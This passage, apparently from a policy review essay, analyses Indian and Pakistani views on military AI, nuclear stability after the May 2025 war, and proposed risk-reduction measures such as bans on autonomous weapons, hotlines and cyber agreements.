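| Ballistic missile defence | 4.1 | 3.1 | 4.0 | 3.3 |
| Anti-satellite weapons, non-kinetic | 3.5 | 2.6 | 3.2 | 2.3 |
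| Anti-satellite weapons, kinetic | 3.4 | 2.6 | 3.3 | 2.5 |

In the survey, the Pakistani experts were on average less than 0.2 points more negative than the Indian experts about AI's effect on crisis prevention, but a full point more negative about the effect of the four weapons. Sial lists missile defence and anti-satellite weapons among the Indian developments that worry her. The survey therefore supports her concern about Indian hardware, but it gives little sign that Pakistani experts fear AI more than Indian experts do.

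Repussard and colleagues suspect that people are biased towards technologies their own country has developed. They may be right, but Indian missile defence threatens Pakistan's missiles and not India's, so Pakistanis would have reason to dislike it even without this bias.

The sample is too small to support strong conclusions. BASIC published averages without showing how widely the answers varied. If individual scores typically differed from their group's average by 1.5 points, chance alone would produce a gap of at least one point on any given item about 6% of the time. BASIC or its contacts already knew many of the respondents. Everyone answered before the war of May 2025, which could have changed their views.

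### Pakistan alone, or China as well

Sial leaves China out of her account of India's weapons. Roy describes India as having two nuclear-armed neighbours and being wary of China's modernisation, Pakistan's growing arsenal and the partnership between the two countries. Kulshrestha writes about India's unresolved border disputes with two neighbours and about insurgencies inside India. Topychkanov notes that some Indian scholars object to discussing nuclear weapons under the label "South Asia" because it leaves out the threat from China.

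Indian officials still describe their problem this way. Rana (2026) interviewed General Upendra Dwivedi, the army chief, in June 2026 for *Army gearing up for a two-and-a-half front challenge*. The two fronts are China and Pakistan, and the half usually means insurgency at home. Dwivedi's priorities included real-time surveillance using many kinds of sensors and long-range precision fire, both of which worry Sial.

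In February 2025, BASIC brought Indian and Pakistani specialists together in Istanbul. The Indians said their country was investing in missile defence and anti-satellite weapons in response to China's advances. Repussard and colleagues explain that this does little to reassure Pakistan, because a weapon bought with China in mind can often hit Pakistan too, and that giving it up to calm Pakistan would leave India more exposed to China. Pakistan's partnership with China raises similar fears in India, though participants thought Pakistan might be getting less Chinese technology than people assume.

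The Indian authors better explain why India is arming. Sial's account of how this looks from Pakistan can still be correct, because the threat to Pakistan's second-strike capability depends on what the weapons can do. Their range and location would help show whether India intends them for use against Pakistan. The Agni-V missile, which India tested with multiple warheads in 2024, can fly more than 5,000 kilometres, much farther than India needs to reach Pakistan. Surveillance drones that patrol only the Pakistani border, or crews that practise hunting mobile launchers in terrain like Pakistan's, would support Sial's account.

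### Indian doctrine or a dangerous region

Sial thinks the main danger is that India is moving towards counterforce and pre-emption, and that AI could make this strategy more practical. Roy writes about the stability–instability paradox and does not discuss India's nuclear doctrine. The paradox is the idea that nuclear weapons make all-out war less likely but allow, and may even encourage, smaller conflicts. Roy thinks almost any new military development can unsettle a region where this holds, so she denies that technology is solely responsible for the region's instability.

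The war of May 2025 began much as Roy's account would predict. On 22 April, attackers killed more than two dozen people at Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir. India responded in May with Operation Sindoor, which *How Operation Sindoor Defined a New Era of Technology in Defence* (Adarsh, 2026) describes as a precision strike on terrorist infrastructure. The war stayed limited, as the paradox suggests, and its outbreak can be explained without new technology.

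The operation's later course gives more support to Sial's argument. India went on to hit Pakistani military bases, including the facilities near the tunnels at Sargodha. General Dwivedi has since said that the operation's lessons are now part of army doctrine, according to *Indian Army prepared for both short and intense conflicts* (2026), a summary of his interview with the Times of India. This shows a greater readiness to use conventional force, but not a plan to disarm Pakistan.

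Roy's explanation is incomplete, because an unstable region becomes more dangerous if one country in it plans to strike first. Topychkanov reports that many experts already doubted whether India would strictly keep its promise not to use nuclear weapons first. India's target lists from May 2025 would be the best evidence for or against Sial's reading of Indian doctrine. It would count heavily against her reading if planners deliberately avoided missile garrisons and warhead stores, and heavily in its favour if they chose Sargodha because of the tunnels.

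### How soon AI will reach strategic systems

Roy, Kulshrestha and Sial have different expectations here, and nationality doesn't explain the differences. Roy expects a long delay. Kulshrestha says swarm warfare will soon be feasible. Sial thinks it is too early for a firm judgement on the long-term effects, but describes parts of Pakistan's command system as already automated.

India's recent projects mostly fit Roy's prediction that support uses would come first. In July, IANS reported in *Army Central Command Chief on Tech-Driven Warfare* (2026) that the army's Central Command has been working on AI for military logistics with a transport university and industry experts, including some from Microsoft. In October, the headquarters that coordinates India's three services signed a memorandum of understanding with Sarvam, an Indian AI company. The agreement covers research, knowledge management,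 training and decision support, among other areas, according to Hindustan Times' *Armed forces sign MoU with Sarvam to boost AI capabilities* (2026). The partners plan to develop and deploy applications for the army, navy and air force, according to Free Press Journal's *Sarvam AI Signs MoU With HQ IDS To Develop Indigenous AI Systems* (2026).

This memorandum is a statement of intent and does not show that any system is in service. It does support Topychkanov's forecast that India would turn to private companies because they might be more efficient than its state-owned arms industry. The armed forces are also considering uses of AI beyond logistics. A military seminar in Pune in November covered AI-enabled weapons, autonomous systems and defences against them, according to Prokerala's *Air Marshal Tejinder Singh stresses AI-linked operational preparedness* (2026).

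Evidence on the use of AI in the 2025 war is less clear. Adarsh writes that AI played a role in Operation Sindoor. Bordoloi (2025), in *The Major Threat to India's AI War Capability*, writes that the operation made India recognise the need for machine learning in command and control, ground combat and logistics, which suggests that there was still a lot to do. He also argues that the armed forces need a supply of Indian technology to be ready for AI. Both men are commentators on a technology website, and their articles cannot replace an official account of which systems chose or ranked targets. The use of drones is easier to document. General Dwivedi said in June 2026 that the army was adding them to every formation, but a drone may have a human pilot and very little AI.

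Pakistan's military AI is harder to assess than India's. Its air force opened a Centre of Artificial Intelligence and Computing in 2020, but outsiders know little about what its armed forces have put into service. BASIC's respondents generally judged India to be ahead, though Repussard and colleagues warn that this may partly reflect how little Pakistan publishes. The exception was AI for information warfare, where respondents from each country thought the other was ahead. This is a small example of Sial's point that each country may be reacting to an imagined rival.

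Roy's timetable now looks too slow in one respect, because AI has since gone through something like the further revolution she thought necessary. More of any remaining delay must therefore come from India's procurement habits. The distinction between support and mission-critical uses may also matter less than she thought, since decision-support software could shape a decision to attack. To test her prediction properly, outsiders would need to know whether AI feeds into India's early-warning or nuclear command systems, and procurement announcements and seminar programmes are unlikely to reveal that.

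### A way around nuclear war, or a way into it

Kulshrestha and Sial disagree most about how powerful conventional weapons would affect the risk of nuclear war, because he considers them from the attacker's side and she from the target's. Kulshrestha sees them as a way for a country such as India to inflict enormous damage without using nuclear weapons. Sial argues that accurate conventional weapons could destroy Pakistan's nuclear forces and leave it unable to retaliate. The same drone swarm could serve either purpose, since drones that can search for tanks can also search for missile launchers.

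Kulshrestha's idea has some appeal for a government that has promised not to use nuclear weapons first, because it could use a swarm to punish an attack or stop an army without breaking that promise. But Pakistan has made no such promise. If a swarm did as much damage as a nuclear weapon, Pakistan's leaders would have little reason to treat it as a lesser kind of attack, and they might respond with nuclear weapons. A much less damaging swarm might stay below Pakistan's nuclear threshold, but it would not be the substitute he describes. His argument is strongest for a swarm between these extremes, used against forces on a battlefield, where it could replace a small nuclear weapon without threatening the survival of the Pakistani state or its arsenal.

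The 2025 war stayed conventional, but it did far less damage than Kulshrestha has in mind, so it is weak evidence of how Pakistan would respond to a much larger attack. Pakistan also seems to want more conventional options. In August 2025 its prime minister, Shehbaz Sharif, announced a new Army Rocket Force Command. More conventional missiles could let Pakistan answer an attack without using nuclear weapons, though India might mistake them for nuclear-armed ones.

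The responses to BASIC's survey gave Kulshrestha's argument little support. Indians and Pakistanis both rated AI for weapons below the midpoint for preventing and managing crises. The two groups differed most on hypersonic cruise missiles, which Pakistanis rated at 2.3 for crisis prevention and Indians at 3.6. India has a clear lead in these fast weapons, so the result fits Sial's argument better than Kulshrestha's.

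We could learn more from Pakistan's records of May 2025 than from any survey. If its commanders moved launchers out of their garrisons or brought warheads to the launchers after India hit the bases, conventional strikes had already begun to push Pakistan towards nuclear readiness, as Sial feared. If the warheads stayed in storage, there may be more room for conventional war below the nuclear threshold than she allows.

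## Measures proposed to reduce the risk

Sial ends her chapter by saying that people should never give up control over strategic decisions or command-and-control systems, however far technology advances. She proposes no treaty, hotline or talks to support this rule.

Topychkanov writes in his conclusions that he, Sial and Dmitry Stefanovich, the Russian contributor, each recommend a regional dialogue on nuclear modernisation and doctrine, including the role of AI. Stefanovich's chapter calls for such talks, but Sial's does not, so the editor's summary is the only basis for citing her in support of a dialogue. Pakistan could follow her own rule without talking to India, but India would then have no way of knowing that Pakistan was following it.

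### What human control would require

Sial's rule covers command-and-control systems as well as the decision to launch. Yet she also counts a "fully automated" system that tracks Pakistan's strategic forces among the country's strengths, so she must accept software that gathers and displays information. She does not say whether such software may also rank threats or recommend a response.

*Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025), written for SIPRI, examines official statements and expert writing from the nuclear-armed states. It finds broad agreement that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but no shared idea of what "human control" means. Some states may equate it with a human "in the loop", which usually means that a person must approve an action, while others may mean a human "on the loop",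 who can only step in to stop one. States have also not said which steps before a launch decision, such as warning and targeting, people must control.

During the war of May 2025, an Indian missile strike hit the Nur Khan air base in Rawalpindi, near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. According to an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister, the country had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether the incoming BrahMos carried a nuclear warhead. An officer who approves a computer's assessment in that time is formally in control but can hardly check anything, so it matters how control is defined. Pakistan stored its warheads separately, which gave its leaders some protection from a hasty decision. If it kept them ready to launch, Sial's rule would have to specify how much time and information a person needs.

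The Blueprint for Action from a 2024 summit on responsible military AI calls for human control and involvement in nuclear decisions, and Pakistan was among the states that backed it. According to Su and colleagues, India has no clear official position on AI and nuclear weapons, though it has said publicly that only a political council can authorise nuclear use.

Sahar Khan wants India and Pakistan to promise publicly that they will never delegate launch authority to autonomous systems. Specialists at BASIC's Istanbul meeting discussed a similar promise. Repussard and colleagues report that some thought it politically impossible unless the United States, Russia, China, France and Britain went first. Neither India nor Pakistan has shown any interest in autonomous launch, so the promise would require little of them, but compliance would be impossible to inspect. Its main benefit would be to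 make a later change of policy more embarrassing, and it would not reduce automation bias.

### A ban on autonomous weapons

Kumaraguru proposes a treaty that forbids countries to develop, produce or use LAWS. She argues that machines have no moral agency and can't make the judgements that the laws of war require. One of her examples is a child who picks up a weapon lying by the road. If a machine killed that child unlawfully, it would be unclear whether the manufacturer, programmer or commander was responsible.

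She sets a high standard for human control. The operator must understand the situation, have enough information and time to make legal and ethical judgements, and be able to intervene immediately before the weapon uses force. Someone who only approves the machine's suggestions would not meet it. Air-defence crews with less than a minute to react might struggle to meet this standard even with weapons that are not currently considered autonomous.

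Kumaraguru's precedent for a ban on autonomous weapons is a 1995 protocol that pre-emptively banned blinding laser weapons. The protocol belongs to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose members have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014. They decide by consensus, so a few states can block progress, and Kumaraguru suggests that supporters of a ban may have to negotiate elsewhere. That could produce a treaty faster, but the countries with the most advanced weapons could stay out. India and Pakistan stayed out of the negotiations for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons.

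Topychkanov objects that she doesn't explain at length how anyone would verify a ban. This is a serious problem, because a drone that waits for human approval can look like one that doesn't, and a software update could remove the need for approval. He suggests that states could announce deployments of LAWS in advance and confine them to agreed locations. Those measures would suit a treaty limiting the weapons much better than one banning them. He also points out that nuclear arms control offers no example of a ban on a technology still in research and development. The laser protocol partly answers this, but autonomy has far more military uses than blinding lasers had.

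Even a well-enforced ban would leave most of Sial's concerns unaddressed, because people could remain in charge of the surveillance and missiles she fears. Su and colleagues write that the BrahMos missiles India fired in May 2025 had AI-based guidance and target recognition. Their source is an article from CISS in Islamabad, so the claim needs better confirmation. If it is correct, people chose to launch the missiles, which then used AI on the way to the target, and it is unclear whether a ban would cover them.

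Pakistan and India disagree about binding rules on autonomous weapons. Pakistan is among the more vocal supporters of legally binding limits, as Sahar Khan explains, while India takes part in the international talks but resists categorical bans and prefers flexible, non-binding norms. In May 2024 Pakistan submitted a paper on what a treaty should contain, including restrictions on how armed forces operate these weapons and a national body to investigate violations. Pakistan's position is hard to reconcile with Topychkanov's judgement in 2020 that neither country was attracted to a ban on developing and producing lethal autonomous weapon systems.

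Pakistan's support for binding limits may be partly strategic, because they would restrict India more if India is ahead. Pakistan has also continued to pursue related technology. In February 2026, its air force held an exercise called Golden Eagle, in which crewed aircraft worked with strike drones and loitering munitions, which circle an area before attacking. The exercise does not prove that any of these weapons chose targets without human involvement.

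Participants in BASIC's Istanbul meeting considered a regional ban on deploying fully autonomous weapons. They liked the idea but saw three obstacles. A rule about where each side may deploy its weapons would raise the question of who owns the disputed territory. Countries had also not agreed in international talks on definitions or on legal and ethical issues, and including China would make a ban harder to achieve.

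Su and colleagues suggest a narrower measure, an international ban on autonomous nuclear weapon systems. They think no such system is in use yet, so no government would have to give one up. The ban might need to cover autonomous platforms that can carry either nuclear or conventional weapons, because otherwise a state could evade it by calling a system conventional. This seems the most achievable of the proposed bans, though it would address the risk that is furthest from happening in South Asia.

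### What India and Pakistan have already agreed

Topychkanov lists four agreements meant to build confidence between the two countries:

| Year | What the agreement does |
|---|---|
| 1988 | Bans attacks on each other's nuclear facilities and requires an exchange of lists of them every 1 January |
| 2005 | Moves the hotline between the two directors general of military operations to a fibre-optic link |
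| 2005 | Requires notice of missile tests |
| 2007 | Aims to reduce the risk of nuclear accidents and unauthorised use |

None of these agreements has a verification mechanism. Under the 1988 agreement, either country could leave a site off its list and the other could not check. Each has a reason to omit a secret warhead store, since listing it would reveal its location to an attacker. The notification agreement covers only ballistic missiles, so it excludes cruise missiles such as India's BrahMos and Pakistan's Babur.

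The agreements have nevertheless been durable. By January 2025 the two countries had exchanged their lists 34 times without interruption, including during the Kargil war of 1999 and after the Mumbai attacks and the crisis of 2019. That count predates the war of May 2025 and cannot show whether all four agreements still operate. The exchange due in January 2026 and any notices before missile tests since the war would be better evidence. The military hotline's channel, at least, seems to have worked during the fighting. India's foreign secretary said on 10 May 2025 that Pakistan's director general of military operations had called his Indian counterpart that afternoon and that they had agreed to stop firing.

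Three of the four agreements in the table came during the Composite Dialogue of 2004–2008, which India froze after the Mumbai attacks. This suggests that agreement may depend on broader talks between the two countries. Meegoda warns that without progress on the region's border disputes, even the best risk-reduction measures could collapse at any moment. This may be a little too strong, since the exchange of lists continued for many years after the dialogue, but there has been no comparable run of new agreements.

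### Cyberattacks on nuclear command

The most developed proposal from Istanbul would extend the 1988 agreement to cover cyberattacks. Each country would promise not to use cyberweapons against the other's nuclear command systems or the satellites that support them. Some participants also wanted to protect data centres of national importance. Two Indians, Ruhee Neog and Hina Pandey, and two Pakistanis, Rabia Akhtar and the former SPD official Adil Sultan, describe the proposal in the report by Repussard and colleagues.

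It makes sense to build on an agreement that both governments regard as a success, but a computer intrusion is harder to detect than a physical attack on a reactor. An intruder can stay in a network for months, and the victim may not know who it is. Participants doubted that either side would trust the promise in an intense crisis. Sahar Khan prefers informal understandings that would also cover systems close to nuclear command. These might be easier to reach than a formal agreement, but they would be even easier to deny or reinterpret.

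Meegoda also prioritises restraint in cyberspace, especially for operations that can cause physical damage. He worries that an armed group could obtain something like Stuxnet, the computer virus that sabotaged Iranian centrifuges, and that the victim would blame the neighbouring state. A promise between governments would not stop such a group, and would help only if the accused government could quickly and credibly deny responsibility.

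### Hotlines and risk-reduction centres

Meegoda wants China, India and Pakistan to set up nuclear risk-reduction centres like those of the United States and Russia. These permanent offices exchange notifications and information, so officials already have a working channel when something goes wrong. The American centre added cyber incidents to its work in 2013. People who regularly exchange routine messages should also find it easier to send an urgent one.

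Saalman and Topychkanov (2021), in *Reinvigorating South Asian Nuclear Transparency and Confidence-Building Measures*, consider such a centre only moderately viable. They held workshops and interviews with Chinese, Indian, Pakistani, Russian and American experts, then sorted their proposals by how viable they seemed. They expected mistrust to hinder even the version they assessed, which would deal with nuclear security, radiological accidents and terrorism, all easier subjects than military AI.

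Meegoda also insists that agreements should be legally binding, because India and Pakistan can too easily avoid keeping political promises. The 1988 agreement provides some support for his view, as does a Pakistani expert's complaint to Saalman and Topychkanov about missed opportunities and violations under the Lahore Declaration of 1999. But the 1988 agreement may have lasted because it requires so little. An Indian military expert told Saalman and Topychkanov that both countries resist formal agreements to avoid public criticism at home. Insisting on a treaty could therefore result in no agreement at all.

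More recent proposals are less formal. Sahar Khan recommends a dedicated channel for drone incidents, with agreed procedures for identifying who launched a drone. She also wants each military to adopt "pause-and-verify" rules for automated air defences, which would require a crew to get a second confirmation before engaging additional targets during an ambiguous alert. The Istanbul participants suggested creating a hotline for cyber threats to nuclear systems and using the existing military hotline to discuss worries about AI.

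Speed is the main difficulty for all these channels. Nobody can make a useful phone call in 45 seconds, and a hotline has little value if the person who answers has no authority to act, as Saalman and Topychkanov note. A hotline could still help in the hours after a strike, when leaders decide whether to retaliate. Khan's pause rule is better suited to the first minute because it needs no call to the other side. A country that follows it might lose some of its defences in a real attack, so air-defence commanders may oppose it.

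### Rules at sea and monitoring from the air

Meegoda's other main proposal is an incidents-at-sea agreement like the one the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972 to prevent collisions between their vessels. Topychkanov thinks a South Asian version should also cover autonomous weapons. Such an agreement regulates what ships do without restricting what navies may build, so it avoids some of the problems of a ban. Su and colleagues recommend the same approach for AI-enabled weapons more generally.

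The 1972 model fits ships better than underwater drones because two captains can see each other's vessels and exchange signals. Stefanovich points out that a signal sent to an underwater vehicle may never arrive, or may reveal where the vehicle is. An agreement would probably have to set rules for how each navy programs its drones before they leave port, and the other navy could not easily check this.

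Topychkanov proposes that China, India and Pakistan sign an agreement to monitor one another from the air, modelled on the 1992 Open Skies Treaty, which let members fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory. AI could help them interpret the images. For instance, if India saw that Pakistani troops were holding a routine exercise, it might not mistake the movement for preparations for war.

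Pakistan would strongly object to observation flights modelled on the Open Skies Treaty, because images that show whether an army is mobilising could also help an attacker find its hidden launchers. Restricting flights to agreed areas near the border might avoid this but would reveal less. The treaty has also lost much of its appeal as a model since the United States announced its withdrawal in May 2020, a month after SIPRI published the volume, and Russia began its own withdrawal procedures the following January.

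### Openness about research

Topychkanov's simplest proposal is for each country to publish more about its military AI research. Each government could do this without waiting for another, and he thinks the openness of Euro-Atlantic countries offers an example. This would address Sial's worry that India and Pakistan may each be reacting to AI that the other does not have.

Publishing a list of military AI projects would reassure the other side only if it believed the list. A government with no AI for hunting missile launchers could say so truthfully, but a government hiding such a programme would say the same. Admitting to one could cause the alarm that openness is supposed to prevent. Modest disclosures about how armed forces test their software, and when a person must approve its output, seem more useful than a list of projects.

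### Talks on doctrine and the problem of China

Stefanovich wants nuclear modernisation and doctrine, including the role of machine learning and autonomy, to be a permanent subject of bilateral and multilateral talks. His chapter is about Russia, but his reasoning applies more widely. Countries sometimes misjudge one another's nuclear forces, and regular talks give them a chance to correct those mistakes before a crisis.

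He also acknowledges that nuclear-armed states are often deliberately ambiguous. Talks on doctrine would soon run into Pakistan's refusal to state its nuclear threshold. AI might be easier to start with, since officials could discuss false alarms or the testing of warning software without revealing that threshold. Saalman and Topychkanov consider multilateral consultations on AI, autonomous weapons and nuclear risk among the more viable proposals.

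Indian experts said that little could progress in the long term without China, but most of the Chinese experts opposed three-way nuclear talks with India and Pakistan, because China would have to take sides and acknowledge both as nuclear weapon states. According to Topychkanov's chapter, Pakistan would like a nuclear arms control agreement with India, but India is more concerned about China's arsenal, and China has shown no interest in exchanging data with India.

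Separate talks between China and India and between India and Pakistan could avoid some of the difficulties of three-way talks. Saalman and Topychkanov consider China–India nuclear dialogues more viable than three-way ones, provided they begin unofficially. Because India also arms against China, separate talks would work better for explaining doctrine or preventing accidents than for reducing forces.

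With official India–Pakistan talks frozen, the Istanbul participants proposed an unofficial working group of technical experts and policymakers. They suggested modelling it on the Standing Consultative Commission, which the United States and the Soviet Union created under their first strategic arms agreements to handle compliance questions. The comparison is loose, since the commission consisted of officials with treaties to interpret, and an unofficial group would have neither official status nor treaties. It could still begin with a task that doesn't require government permission, such as agreeing on what Indians and Pakistanis each mean by human control.
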